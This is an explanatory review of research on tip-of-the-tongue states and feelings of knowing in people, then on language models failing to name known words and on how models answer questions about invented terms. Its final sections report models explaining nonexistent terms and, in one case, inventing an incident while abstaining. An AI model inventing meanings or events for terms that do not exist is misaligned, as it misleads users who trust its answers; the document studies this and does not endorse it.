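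A rival explanation is blocking, in which a similar word comes to mind and prevents recall of the target. In *Age, blocking and the tip of the tongue state* (1990), people aged 52 to 78 heard or read definitions of rare words, each followed by another word. They had more tip-of-the-tongue states when that word sounded like the target, though the effect was smaller in older people. The similar sound may have blocked retrieval, or it may have helped by giving fragments of the target to people who would otherwise have said they didn't know it. Distinguishing these explanations also requires counting how often people find the target. Cleary and Schwartz cite work by Kornell and Metcalfe which found that the wrong words people think of are a result of the tip-of-the-tongue state, not its cause.

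Cleary and Schwartz classify the transmission-deficit model as a direct-access theory because it treats the tip-of-the-tongue feeling as a direct product of the failed retrieval, but they think people infer the feeling from whatever clues they have. The model's explanation of the failure can be right under either view, since weak connections could block the word while the fragments that get through make it feel close. Brown (1991) reports in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* that people resolve about half of these states while still in them. Someone in that state therefore has good reason to say "I cannot name it yet" and keep searching, provided a target exists.

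## What people feel when the answer does not exist

Schwartz (1998), in *Illusory Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, asked people questions that have no correct answer. Any tip-of-the-tongue state during one of these questions had to be illusory, because there was nothing to recall.

### Searching for a name that was never there

In Schwartz's first experiment, people saw fictional animals, some with names and some without. Some people later had tip-of-the-tongue states for unnamed animals. They could not have learned names for these animals elsewhere, because the animals did not exist outside the experiment.

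The second experiment mixed ordinary general-knowledge questions with questions with no correct answer, and all 31 participants had at least one illusory state. In *Do We Know What We Know?*, Hagood, Pierre and Fulton later reused Schwartz's questions, 79 with answers and 20 without. One of the unanswerable questions asks for the name of Mercury's moon, and another for the only living reptile that flies. Mercury has no moon, and living reptiles can at best glide. Both questions presuppose that a name exists, as does "What is the word for this?"

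All 31 people had at least one illusory state, which shows that almost anyone can have them, but this result would not be surprising even if people had them on only one in five unanswerable questions. If a person has an illusory state on a fraction r of unanswerable questions, the chance of at least one in 20 questions is 1 − (1 − r)²⁰. This is 88% when r is 10% and 99% when r is 20%. At 20%, there is a 70% chance that all 31 people would have at least one, assuming they are equally prone to it.

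The feeling is useful for abstention to the extent that it occurs more often when a target exists. Suppose it accompanied 30% of failures to recall a real answer and 15% of unanswerable questions. It would be twice as common when an answer existed, but its AUC for telling the two kinds of question apart would be only 0.575, because most questions of either kind would not produce the feeling.

An illusory state may still have a real word behind it. Someone asked about the flying reptile may be trying to recall *pterodactyl*, and someone asked about Mercury may half-remember a moon of Mars. Koriat (1998), in *Illusions of Knowing*, lists "neighboring targets" among the things that can mislead retrieval. This possibility partly defends the direct-access account, because the monitor it proposes would have detected a word that is in memory. Detecting that word doesn't help the person searching,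 since it is not the answer.

Hagood and colleagues tested whether expectations also contribute to the feeling. They told some of their 99 students that 75% of earlier students had answered most of the questions correctly, told others that 25% had, and told the rest nothing. The students who heard 75% had a higher ratio of illusory states to confirmed ones, where an answer existed and the student knew it, but they did not have more confirmed states. This suggests that believing one ought to know the answer can produce the feeling without any contribution from memory. The evidence is thin because the effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the students who heard 25% also had a higher ratio of illusory states. The researchers had not predicted this second result, and suspect that these students did not see 25% as low.

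### Do illusory states feel different?

Schwartz et al. (2000), in *The phenomenology of real and illusory tip-of-the-tongue states*, asked people whether their tip-of-the-tongue states were strong or weak, emotional or not, and imminent or not, meaning that the word seemed about to arrive. States for unanswerable questions tended to be weaker, less emotional and less imminent than states for answerable ones.

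A real difference between averages can still be a poor guide to individual cases. In an invented example, 80 of 100 states concern real answers and 20 are illusory. Of the states for real answers, 60% are strong, compared with 40% of the illusory ones. That gives 48 real and 8 illusory strong states, and 32 real and 12 illusory weak ones. A weak state is about twice as likely as a strong one to be illusory (27% against 14%), but a person who took every weak state as a sign that no answer existed would be wrong about 73% of them.

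The same three features also varied among answerable questions. People were more likely to recognise the answer later after strong, emotional or imminent states, and more likely to recall it after emotional or imminent ones. Strong states were followed by more recall only when the person had first given a wrong answer. A weak feeling may therefore mean either that the answer is hard to reach or that it does not exist, so it supports saying "I cannot name it" much better than it supports saying "there is no such term".

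### Feeling sure of the first letter

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state often feel that they already have part of the word. Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, tested whether they do. Every question had an answer, so the word existed even if the feeling of remembering part of it was an illusion. In some experiments, the researchers made people guess the first letter of every answer they could not recall, whether or not they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state, and say whether they knew the letter. This prevents people from appearing to know more merely because they guess more often.

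Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion* gives averages across several of the experiments, in which students answered 80 general-knowledge questions.

| | First-letter guess was right | Student thought it was right |
|---|---|---|
| In a tip-of-the-tongue state | about 11% | 58% |
| Not in one | about 8% | 7% |

For every 100 of these states, students believed in 58 of their guesses at a letter, but only 11 guesses were right. Even if they believed in all 11, at least 47 of the guesses they believed in were wrong, and at most 19% were right. Outside these states, students believed in about as many guesses as they got right. A further experiment found the same kind of illusion for a detail of the context.

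These figures are hard to reconcile with Brown and McNeill's finding that 57% of guessed first letters were correct. Their figure excluded states in which the student never identified a target, but even if every guess in those states had been wrong, the overall rate would have been 37%. Some of the gap may be due to Brown and McNeill choosing words that their students would probably know. They also did not correct for how often each letter begins a word, as *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* notes.

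People can get part of a word right without knowing the word. Koriat and Lieblich traced correct fragments to knowledge of the particular word and knowledge of the class of words it belongs to. For example, someone looking for the name of an inflammation can guess that it ends in *-itis*. They could make the same guess about an inflammation that nobody has named, so a plausible fragment is weak evidence that a term exists.

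The tip-of-the-tongue feeling can still predict a little about whether people will recognize a real answer, even though they are badly wrong about the letters. Scientific American cites earlier research in which people picked the right multiple-choice answer after 55% of tip-of-the-tongue states and 42% of other recall failures. Pooling the cases gives a gamma of about 0.26, close to the 0.29 that Nelson, Gerler and Narens found for feelings of knowing.

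Huebert and colleagues' results also call into question Brown and McNeill's explanation that people feel close to a word because they have retrieved part of it. The feeling may instead come first, making people search harder and offer whatever fragments turn up. Cleary suggested to Scientific American that the feeling may start with a familiar question, which signals that something relevant is in memory. *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* (Schwartz and Cleary, 2025) describes a more detailed proposal about familiarity in general, in which a strong match between the present situation and memory turns attention inwards, to a search. The person then notices that they are searching without finding anything, and experiences this as familiarity. If tip-of-the-tongue states work in a similar way, a question about Mercury's moon could easily cause one, because *Mercury* and *moon*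 are both familiar enough to start a search that cannot succeed.

### Deciding quickly that one does not know

Most people asked for a stranger's home telephone number would say at once that they don't know it. Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981), in *Decisions About Ignorance*, explained such quick answers with two stages. People first search for anything relevant to the question. If they find nothing, they answer "don't know" immediately. If they find something, they take longer because they have to check whether it settles the question.

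This explanation predicts, oddly, that telling people a fact is unknown will make them slower to answer "don't know" about it, because it gives them a relevant memory to find and examine. Their experiments confirmed this. People learned a set of statements, some of which said that a certain fact was unknown, and were later slower to answer "don't know" about those facts than about things they had learned nothing about.

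*Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended the work to stories in six experiments. In some conditions, readers again said "don't know" faster when they had read nothing about the answer than when they had read that it was unknown. Their speed was related to how familiar the question was, which fits the idea that people quickly judge familiarity before they look for an answer.

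In reverse lookup, these two kinds of ignorance support different replies. Someone who finds nothing relevant in memory can say only "I cannot name it", while someone who remembers reading that English has no common word for the hollow behind the knee can say "there is no such term", though perhaps more slowly. So speed is a poor guide to how much someone knows about a gap in the vocabulary. People are also unlikely to reject many nonexistent terms quickly, because a description in ordinary words nearly always brings something relevant to mind.

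People who fail to reject a question that has no answer lose time searching for one. Koriat reports that people search longer when their feeling of knowing is stronger, and an illusory feeling prolongs a search that cannot succeed. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) describes the problem more generally. People with many questions to answer spend the most time on those they are least likely to get right, and giving up quickly on very hard ones only partly helps.

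A person who has not stored the fact that a word does not exist can still infer it by reasoning, "If there were a word for this, I would know it." Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, found that people reason this way about statements in general. They rated a statement as less likely to be true when someone did not know about it, and their certainty in this judgment increased with the statement's importance and the person's expertise.

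Probability theory supports them. As before, let e be the probability that a term exists and n the probability that the person would name it if it did. If the person never mistakes a wrong word for the right one, then after finding nothing, the probability that no term exists is

(1 − e)/(1 − en).

Suppose 80% of descriptions have a term. For someone who would name half of the existing terms, a failed search raises the probability that no term exists from 20% to 33%. For someone who would name 90% of them, it rises to 71%, and at 99% it rises to 96%. A failed search is good evidence of a gap only for a person who knows the vocabulary well. Using that evidence properly also requires an accurate estimate of the share of existing terms one would name, and experts can misjudge this.

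### Claiming to know invented things

In research on overclaiming, researchers give people terms, some of them invented, and ask how familiar they are with each one. In a reverse lookup, people would have to find the term themselves. Paulhus and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, used a list of 150 names, events and concepts from several fields, a fifth of which did not exist. The invented items let researchers separate knowledge from a general readiness to say "I know that". Suppose one person claims to know 80% of the real items and 40% of the invented ones, and another claims 50% and 10%. The difference is 40 points for each person, so by this simple measure they distinguish real from invented items equally well, but the first claims to know far more items of both kinds.

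Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance and about 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including *pre-rated stocks*, were invented. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, whatever their actual financial knowledge. In a later study, warning people that some terms were fictitious did not weaken this link, so wanting to impress is probably not the only reason for it. In another study, raising people's opinion of their own geographical knowledge made them more likely to claim familiarity with places that do not exist.

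Believing they are experts can make people either more or less likely to recognise that something does not exist. In Gentner and Collins's inference, this belief is a reason to conclude that an unfamiliar claim is false. But Atir and colleagues found that it can also make an invented term seem familiar, which removes the unfamiliarity the inference depends on.

### How an inferred feeling can be accurate

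Illusory states rule out the strictest form of direct access, in which people have the feeling only when a monitor has found the target. They fit the two inferential accounts better, because a question can seem familiar and fragments of other words can come to mind even when there is no target. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) combined the two accounts. Using general-knowledge questions, they found that familiarity and accessible information both strengthened the feeling of knowing, but that accessible information mattered mostly when the question was already familiar. This pattern appeared in delayed judgments but not in immediate ones. The researchers propose that familiarity acts first and that what people then retrieve adjusts the feeling. An unanswerable question about familiar things would easily seem familiar at that first step.

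These findings don't rule out a mixture of inference and direct access. Hagood and colleagues found that raising expectations increased only illusory states relative to the rest. They concluded that inference explains illusory states, while ordinary ones may still come from direct access.

An inferential feeling can still be right most of the time, since most of what people recall is correct. In Koriat's letter-string experiment, the number of letters that students reported, right or wrong, predicted recognition with a correlation of 0.58. Their feeling of knowing did no better, at 0.55. In a second experiment, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.47. The students seem to have had no information beyond what they had retrieved.

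Accurate memory can make the feeling of knowing accurate only when there is a right answer to remember. When no term fits the description, nothing that comes to mind can be part of one. Ease of recall might still help. In the second experiment, correct letters came to mind faster than wrong ones even when students reported the same number of letters, so fragments that come slowly deserve less trust. But this comparison also used strings the students had seen, so it may not apply when no term exists.

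Some descriptions may mislead nearly everyone. In a study Koriat and Lieblich published in 1977, people read definitions and said whether they knew the word, did not know it or had it on the tip of the tongue. How strongly a definition made people feel they knew the word was unrelated to how well it led them to the right one, and some definitions consistently produced a strong but unjustified feeling of knowing. Averaging this feeling over many people would not correct an error they all share.

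## Words that models know but fail to produce

Language models, like people, can fail to name a word and then pick it out of a list. Xia and colleagues ran 2,406 lookups to find out how often this happens, whether a small hint helps the model produce the word, and whether any signal predicts the failure. Every description in their experiments has a target word.

### Failing 21 times

The English definitions came from WordNet, a lexical database, and the Chinese ones from a Taiwanese dictionary. The researchers removed proper nouns and definitions that gave away part of the word. They then had Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models they later tested, reword the definitions so that no model could match a dictionary entry it had memorised. This left 1,503 English and 903 Chinese items, most of them rare. In a pilot, models had named about 90% of the words common enough to appear in a frequency list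 compiled from subtitles, so two-thirds of the English items are words not on that list.

Six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, answered each item 21 times, once with greedy decoding and 20 times with sampling. A model failed an item only if none of its 21 answers was acceptable. The models failed 15% to 29% of the English items and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones.

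A word missing from 20 samples could still have up to a 14% chance of appearing in any one sample, at 95% confidence. Drawing 20 more samples for the failed items produced the target for 11.2% of those items in English and 4.5% in Chinese.

Some of the failures may be due to the definition. Three of the researchers checked the English ones by hand, and only 330 of the 640 items had a definition that at least two of them agreed picked out a single word. The list of acceptable answers also matters. On a sample of items, replacing Qwen's list with one compiled by Llama-3.1-70B changed 5% to 7% of the English verdicts and 17% to 26% of the Chinese ones.

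### Choosing the word from four options

To test whether a model knew a word it had failed to name, Xia and colleagues showed it the definition with four options. One was the target, and the others were usually a word with a similar spelling, a word with an overlapping definition, and a random word of similar length and frequency. The model saw the options in four different orders. The target counted as recognised if the model chose it at least three times, and as unrecognised if it did so at most once.

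Recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. Overall, the models recognised 89% of the English words they had failed to name and 78% of the Chinese ones. The students tested by Norman and colleagues recognised about a third of the answers they could not recall. The materials are too different for a fair comparison, but the gap suggests that the models' test may have been easy.

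As with the Korean neologisms, some of this success may come from working out which option fits the definition. To measure this, the researchers replaced the target with a decoy, a real word that partly fits the definition but is not an acceptable answer. Models consistently chose the decoy in 28% to 41% of cases. When the target was an option, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy, so working out which option fits explains some of their success but probably not all of it.

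Stricter tests reduce the ratios sharply. When all three wrong options had definitions close to the one shown, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. Four of the models also had to define the word correctly when shown it, and with both requirements the ratios fell to 3.9 and 1.7. They fell to 1.7 and 0.65 when every word that did not clearly pass both tests counted as unrecognised. Under all of these rules, most English failures still look like failures to name a known word, but whether most Chinese failures do depends on the rule.

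### A first letter brings many words back

A hint avoids the weakness of multiple choice because the model still has to produce the word. In the lookup described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B had answered *isolationism* 21 times when the target was *unilateralism*. When told that the word began with *u*, it produced *unilateralism* in all 20 new samples. It never produced the word in 20 samples without the letter or in 20 with a wrong letter.

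Xia and colleagues call this case unusually clean, but the average effect was also large. For each of the 5,178 failures by the six models, they gave the first letter of the English word or the first character of the Chinese word.

| After 21 failed attempts | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Retry with no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
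| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The gain over a plain retry was about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese, and every model improved in both languages. The gain was almost the same, at 50.5 points, for items whose definitions human checkers had confirmed fit only one word, which suggests that the letter helped with more than choosing between equally good answers.

With the hint, the models also produced 49% of the English words they had not recognised, compared with 63% of those they had. In Chinese, they produced 25% and 36%. Failing the multiple-choice test therefore does not show that a model doesn't know a word, and words seem to differ by degree in how easily a model can retrieve them.

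### Retrieval or a search with one more clue?

The letter could work in two ways. It may help the model retrieve a particular word it was already close to producing, as hearing "sa-" can help a person recall *sampan*. Or the model may use the letter as one more condition and search for a word that starts with *u* and fits the definition. Xia and colleagues call this second explanation constrained search. It doesn't require the model to have been close to producing *unilateralism* before the hint.

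Constrained search can explain the main result of each of the three controls. Models given a wrong first letter produce the target less often than on a plain retry, but a search restricted to words beginning with that letter would also miss the target. In another control, the hint was the first letter or character of a pseudoword, an invented form that matches no real word. The models produced the pseudoword in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese ones, so they do not build any string that fits the hint. But the prompt asked for a real word, and a search through real words would not find a pseudoword either.

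In the remaining control, the researchers gave models the first letter of a decoy. Models produced the decoy on 14% to 21% of items in English and 11% to 29% in Chinese. When given the target's first letter on the same items, they produced the target 53% to 73% of the time in English and 20% to 46% in Chinese. A search would also favor the target, since it fits the definition better.

Matching targets with decoys that fit about equally well makes the comparison more informative. In English, the target still came out 62% of the time and the decoy 33%, while in Chinese the figures were 32% and 31%. The English gap is hard to explain by search alone, but it rests on only 44 definitions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 48 percentage points. The English targets might also have come out more often because they are more common words, or because they appeared more often near the words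 of the definition in the training text.

Finding the target inside the model before the hint would be better evidence of retrieval. Cárdenas Piepereit examined three small models and found some information about the name inside them even when naming failed, though apparently less than when it succeeded.

In an ordinary lookup, the first letter is unknown, so a system could try every letter in turn. The decoy results suggest that this would produce plausible wrong words, and only wrong words when the description has no target.

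### Hints and hidden knowledge in factual questions

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried a similar hint on factual questions. Their method, first-token cueing, begins the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and lets the model continue. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three English question sets. Their main results cover only answers of two or more tokens, because the cue would reveal the whole of a one-token answer.

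The cue corrected 22% to 49% of each model's errors, and more than 40% in all but the three weakest models. It also made some right answers wrong, from 4% in a large Llama model to 37% in the smallest Gemma. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong one did too in the Llama 3.1 models. So starting the reply helps only when the first token is the right one.

As with the letters, the token may make the answer easier to guess. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without remembering it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one that led to the same type of answer and that the model had given about the same probability. Four models were more confident when continuing from the right token on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models thus responded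 to something about the correct answer beyond its type, but only weakly.

That preference helps little in finding the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tried 36 possible first characters on each question and chose among the resulting answers by the model's confidence. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but accuracy rose only about as much as with beam search, a standard way of comparing several likely continuations. The correct start usually ranked above most of the others but below the wrong start that the model already preferred.

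These gains seem to conflict with a control by Xia and colleagues, in which first-letter hints for facts such as capitals, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers recovered only 2% of the answers that models recognised but had failed to produce. The two experiments probably tested different failures. Sok and colleagues counted a question as an error after one greedy attempt, whereas Xia and colleagues required 21 misses. A token can also reveal several letters, and a hint about the start of a product does little to help a model calculate it.

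In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how much the models had stored but failed to recall. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact was about to appear, and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the same direction as the text and two in reverse. For instance, if the passage said that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reverse question would ask which band played its first gig there.

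The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they had to answer without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that failures of recall, rather than missing knowledge, now limit how accurately such models answer from memory.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model was counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but as able to recall it only if it passed all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to recall only 66%. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the distortion should be smaller. It is safer to compare results from the same tests. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones, but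 it recalled 85% and 63% of those stored facts, respectively.

Reverse questions are closer to reverse lookup. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the questions followed the order of the text and 74% when they reversed it. With multiple-choice options, most models found reverse questions no harder than forward ones. This fits the results for words, where models often recognised a word that they could not produce from its description, although multiple choice again allows correct answers by elimination.

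Reasoning before answering recovers some of these failures without any hint. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models designed for it recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had apparently not stored. For words, Xia and colleagues asked models to think step by step and list a few candidates. This recovered 31 percentage points more of the English failures than the same number of plain retries, but only 6 points more of the Chinese ones. When time and compute allow, a system should therefore let the model reason before it declines.

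### A failed search says little about whether a term exists

The earlier formula for a failed search applies to models too. Suppose again that 20% of descriptions have no term, and that someone knows that all 21 of a model's answers are wrong. If users' requests were as hard as the English test items, on which Qwen2.5-72B failed 18.7% of the time, the probability that no term exists would be 57%. At its 57.4% failure rate on the Chinese items, the probability would be only 30%. Both figures are too low to claim confidently that the language lacks a word.

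In practice, the evidence is even weaker, because a system needs another signal that an answer like *isolationism* is wrong before it can count the search as failed.

### Signals computed from the model

Xia and colleagues compared four computed signals and a verbal report on the same items. They scored each signal by how well it separated the lookups the model got right from those it failed.

Entropy measures how much the sampled answers disagree. If pᵢ is the share of the 20 samples that give answer i, the entropy in bits is

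H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 when all the samples agree, 1 when they split evenly between two words, and about 4.3 when all 20 differ. High entropy is a warning sign of failure. A system needs only the text of the answers to calculate entropy, but it has to generate 20 of them.

In self-rated truth, often written P(True), the model answers a question and is then shown its answer and asked whether it is correct. The signal is the probability the model gives to the token that means yes or true, regardless of which token it would output. This requires generating one answer, then running the model once more on the text that asks about it.

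The other three signals are available before the model tries to name the word. A probe reads the hidden state that the description produces, which takes one pass but requires access to the model's internal activations. The feeling-of-knowing signal also takes one pass. It is the probability the model gives to the token "Yes" when asked whether it would recognise the word among four candidates. For the spoken rating, the model answers much the same question with a number from 0 to 100, which requires a short generated reply but no special access.

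| Signal | Earliest point available | What it costs or needs | AUC for failure against success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers | After 20 answers | 20 generated answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Self-rated truth | After one answer | One answer, one more pass, token probabilities | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe | Before any answer | One pass, internal activations | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" | Before any answer | One pass, token probabilities | 0.52–0.70 |
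| Spoken rating | Before naming the word | One short reply | 0.50–0.59 |

The ranges cover four models in two languages. All four computed signals did better than chance, and the two most accurate ones were available only after the model had answered. The spoken rating was close to chance. The table gives the rating's best results, which came from a prompt that urged the model to use the full scale and avoid round numbers.

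Even a good signal can fail to detect a confident mistake. Given the description of *unilateralism*, Qwen2.5-72B answered *isolationism* in every sample, so the entropy was 0. A system that declined only when samples disagreed would have given the wrong word, and more samples would not have helped because the model kept making the same error.

The signals were also poor at distinguishing recognised from unrecognised words when the model had failed to produce them. Entropy scored 0.46 to 0.66 and self-rated truth 0.47 to 0.61. The probability of "Yes" did somewhat better than chance in English. Only one of eight probes clearly beat chance when the researchers chose which layer of the model to read using separate items from those they scored. Probes had reached 0.71 when the same items were used for both. For one model, there were only 18 unrecognised English words, so a weak signal could have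 gone unnoticed.

Two baselines help explain what the probes detect. The first predicts failure from features of the item, such as the word's frequency, length and number of tokens. It scored 0.73 to 0.75 in Chinese, higher than every Chinese probe, and 0.60 to 0.61 in English, where most probes did better. The second uses the share of the other five models that failed on the same item. It scored 0.86 to 0.93, higher than any signal in the table. Much of a probe's signal therefore probably reflects how hard the item is for models in general, rather than the particular model's memory.

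Even if the probe mostly measures difficulty, it can help a system decide whether to answer a real lookup, because it needs only the description. Neither baseline could replace it there, since the first needs the target's frequency and length, and the second needs an answer key to decide whether the other models failed.

Sok and colleagues found that the entropy of a model's probabilities for the first token of its answer also predicts whether it will answer a factual question correctly. This entropy measures how uncertain the model is about how to start. It was predictive in all 16 models, with an AUC between about 0.6 and 0.85, and computing it requires only the pass that generates the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, it worked nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer and much better than the entropy at the second or third token.

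Larger models may be better at predicting, before they answer, whether they will be correct. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5 models whether they could answer a factual question correctly, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the prediction. Its AUC was only 0.52 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 0.72 for the one with 7 billion and 0.82 for the one with 32 billion.

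However, such a signal can become less reliable after further training. When Fu and colleagues trained seven models on additional facts, accuracy rose in all seven, but in six the probability of "yes" became worse at predicting which answers would be right. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the signal's AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.52. A developer who updated a model with new words would need to retest the signal and probably reset the level at which the system declines.

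### What models say about their own failures

The spoken rating did poorly partly because the question asked whether the model would recognise the word, and the correct answer is nearly always yes. In English, the models recognised about 98% of the words they could name and 89% of those they could not, so a perfectly accurate yes-or-no reply would separate success from failure with an AUC of only about 0.55. The probability of "Yes" can do better because it varies even when the reply would be the same. But the spoken rating was no better at predicting recognition itself. Among failed lookups, it separated recognised from unrecognised words with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.56.

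Xia and colleagues also let the models reply "TOT" to report a tip-of-the-tongue state. If these reports tracked knowledge, the models should have given them more often for words they recognised.

When asked about a word in a new conversation, a model may answer about a word other than the target that the description also suggests. One model that could name *adventure* from its definition guessed that the word began with "E", apparently because the definition also suggested *escapade*. To avoid this, the researchers told the model that its first answer was wrong and then asked about its state in the same conversation.

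The replies still did not distinguish recognised words from unrecognised ones. The odds of a "TOT" report were 1.06 times as high for recognised words, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.50, where 1 means no difference. In new conversations, the ratio was 0.90. For example, Qwen2.5-72B had recognised *unilateralism* but reported that it did not know the word after being told that *isolationism* was wrong.

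How often a model reported the state depended mainly on its family. Across 14 models in English, reports ranged from 4 of 1,503 lookups for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B. The number of words a model recognised but failed to name varied only about fourfold, from 132 to 521. A user would therefore learn more from such a reply about the model's tendency to report the state than about the word.

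Research on other tasks points to a similar weakness in stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.68, while the probability of the chosen option scored 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was usually much better at predicting the model's later decision. The part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities couldn't account for still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. A model that abstains based on its stated confidence can therefore abstain on the wrong questions.

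*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and several African languages. Stated confidence also ranked answers less well than token probability in both groups of languages.

The advantage of computed signals depends on how they are measured, though. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Across five models and four question sets, stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.70. Token probability averaged 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Switching between these two contexts clearly reversed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

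Their models gave an answer and a probability together, and that probability was far more informative than the ratings in the word experiment. Xia and colleagues collected those ratings before the model answered, and did not ask it to state its confidence in the finished answer. For reverse lookup, then, the evidence against stated confidence is strongest for confidence stated before the model answers.

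## How models respond to invented terms

When a question contains an invented term, any meaning the model gives for it must be made up. This makes invented terms a clean test of abstention, and researchers who study human overclaiming use them for the same reason. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) were early to test language models this way, in *HypoTermQA*. They had GPT-3.5 make up 1,000 terms, then discarded 210 because Google already had results for the exact phrase. Each question paired one of the remaining terms with a real one, as if both existed. GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B gave valid answers to fewer than 6% of these questions. Newer models do much better, though the size of the improvement depends on the question.

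### Building a term that nobody uses

Jung and Gonen built the 62,411 items in PhantomBench by recombining pieces of real names from 17 sources. Of these, 36,901 are terms, which resemble names of abstract concepts, and 25,510 are entities, which resemble names of particular things such as festivals or elections.

A program made the invented term *entermolecule chemistry* from the real term *nuclear chemistry*. The program first blends words from its sources, cutting them where a common prefix or suffix meets the rest of the word. *Enteric* without *-ic* and *macromolecule* without *macro-* give *entermolecule*. It then replaces half of the words in the real term, in this case *nuclear*, with blended words. Next it searches the corpus for the new phrase in four styles of capitalisation, and keeps it only if there are no matches. It then inserts the phrase into a set of questions. Some ask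 whether the term exists, while others assume it does and ask what it means, when it first emerged or where it was discovered.

For entities, the program joins a common fragment to a rarer one, so "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" become a conference called *Methods in Intelligent Human*. Two human raters found the invented entities more generic than rare real ones but saw no significant difference for terms. The terms are therefore the fairer test and are closer to what people seek in a reverse lookup.

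The corpus search removed 28% of the 109,573 generated combinations, so even mechanical recombination often produces a phrase that someone has used. The search also missed some real phrases. When Jung and Gonen gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to Google Search, it flagged 104 of 2,260 sampled items as existing. In another check of 2,260 items, 156 had a close variant in the corpus, such as a different form of one word. Excluding either group barely changed the results.

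Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each answer abstains, and the failure rate is the share of answers that don't. An answer counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, asks for context, suggests that the user meant a similar term, or guesses at a meaning from the parts of the phrase. The score therefore doesn't separate "I don't know this term" from "there is no such term", so a low failure rate doesn't show that a model can correctly say a term doesn't exist.

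Models can also give false information when they abstain. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented information in 11. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, then made up a different incident involving a Delta plane and a derailed train.

### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

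Across the whole benchmark, six open models failed to abstain on an average of 16.2% of questions about existence and 33.4% of questions about meaning. Jung and Gonen tested 17 more models on smaller sets. The table gives failure rates for some of the 23 models on a set of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it emerge? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
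| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, wrongly accepted about 6% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained about 40% when asked what they meant. For invented entities, its failure rates were 9.0% on existence and 30.8% on meaning. The model did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on every question type except the existence of terms. Its failure rate doubled on questions about the dates of terms and rose by 12 percentage points on questions about the meaning of entities.

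The gap matters for abstention because it shows that a model can have usable information about a term and still not act on it. A question about a term's meaning presupposes that it has one, and models tend to answer as if it does. Questions about dates and places also presuppose that the term exists, yet most models fail on them less often. Jung and Gonen suggest that this is because such questions allow fewer plausible answers. Their scoring may also contribute, since it counts a model as abstaining when it refuses to give a date but still treats the term as real.

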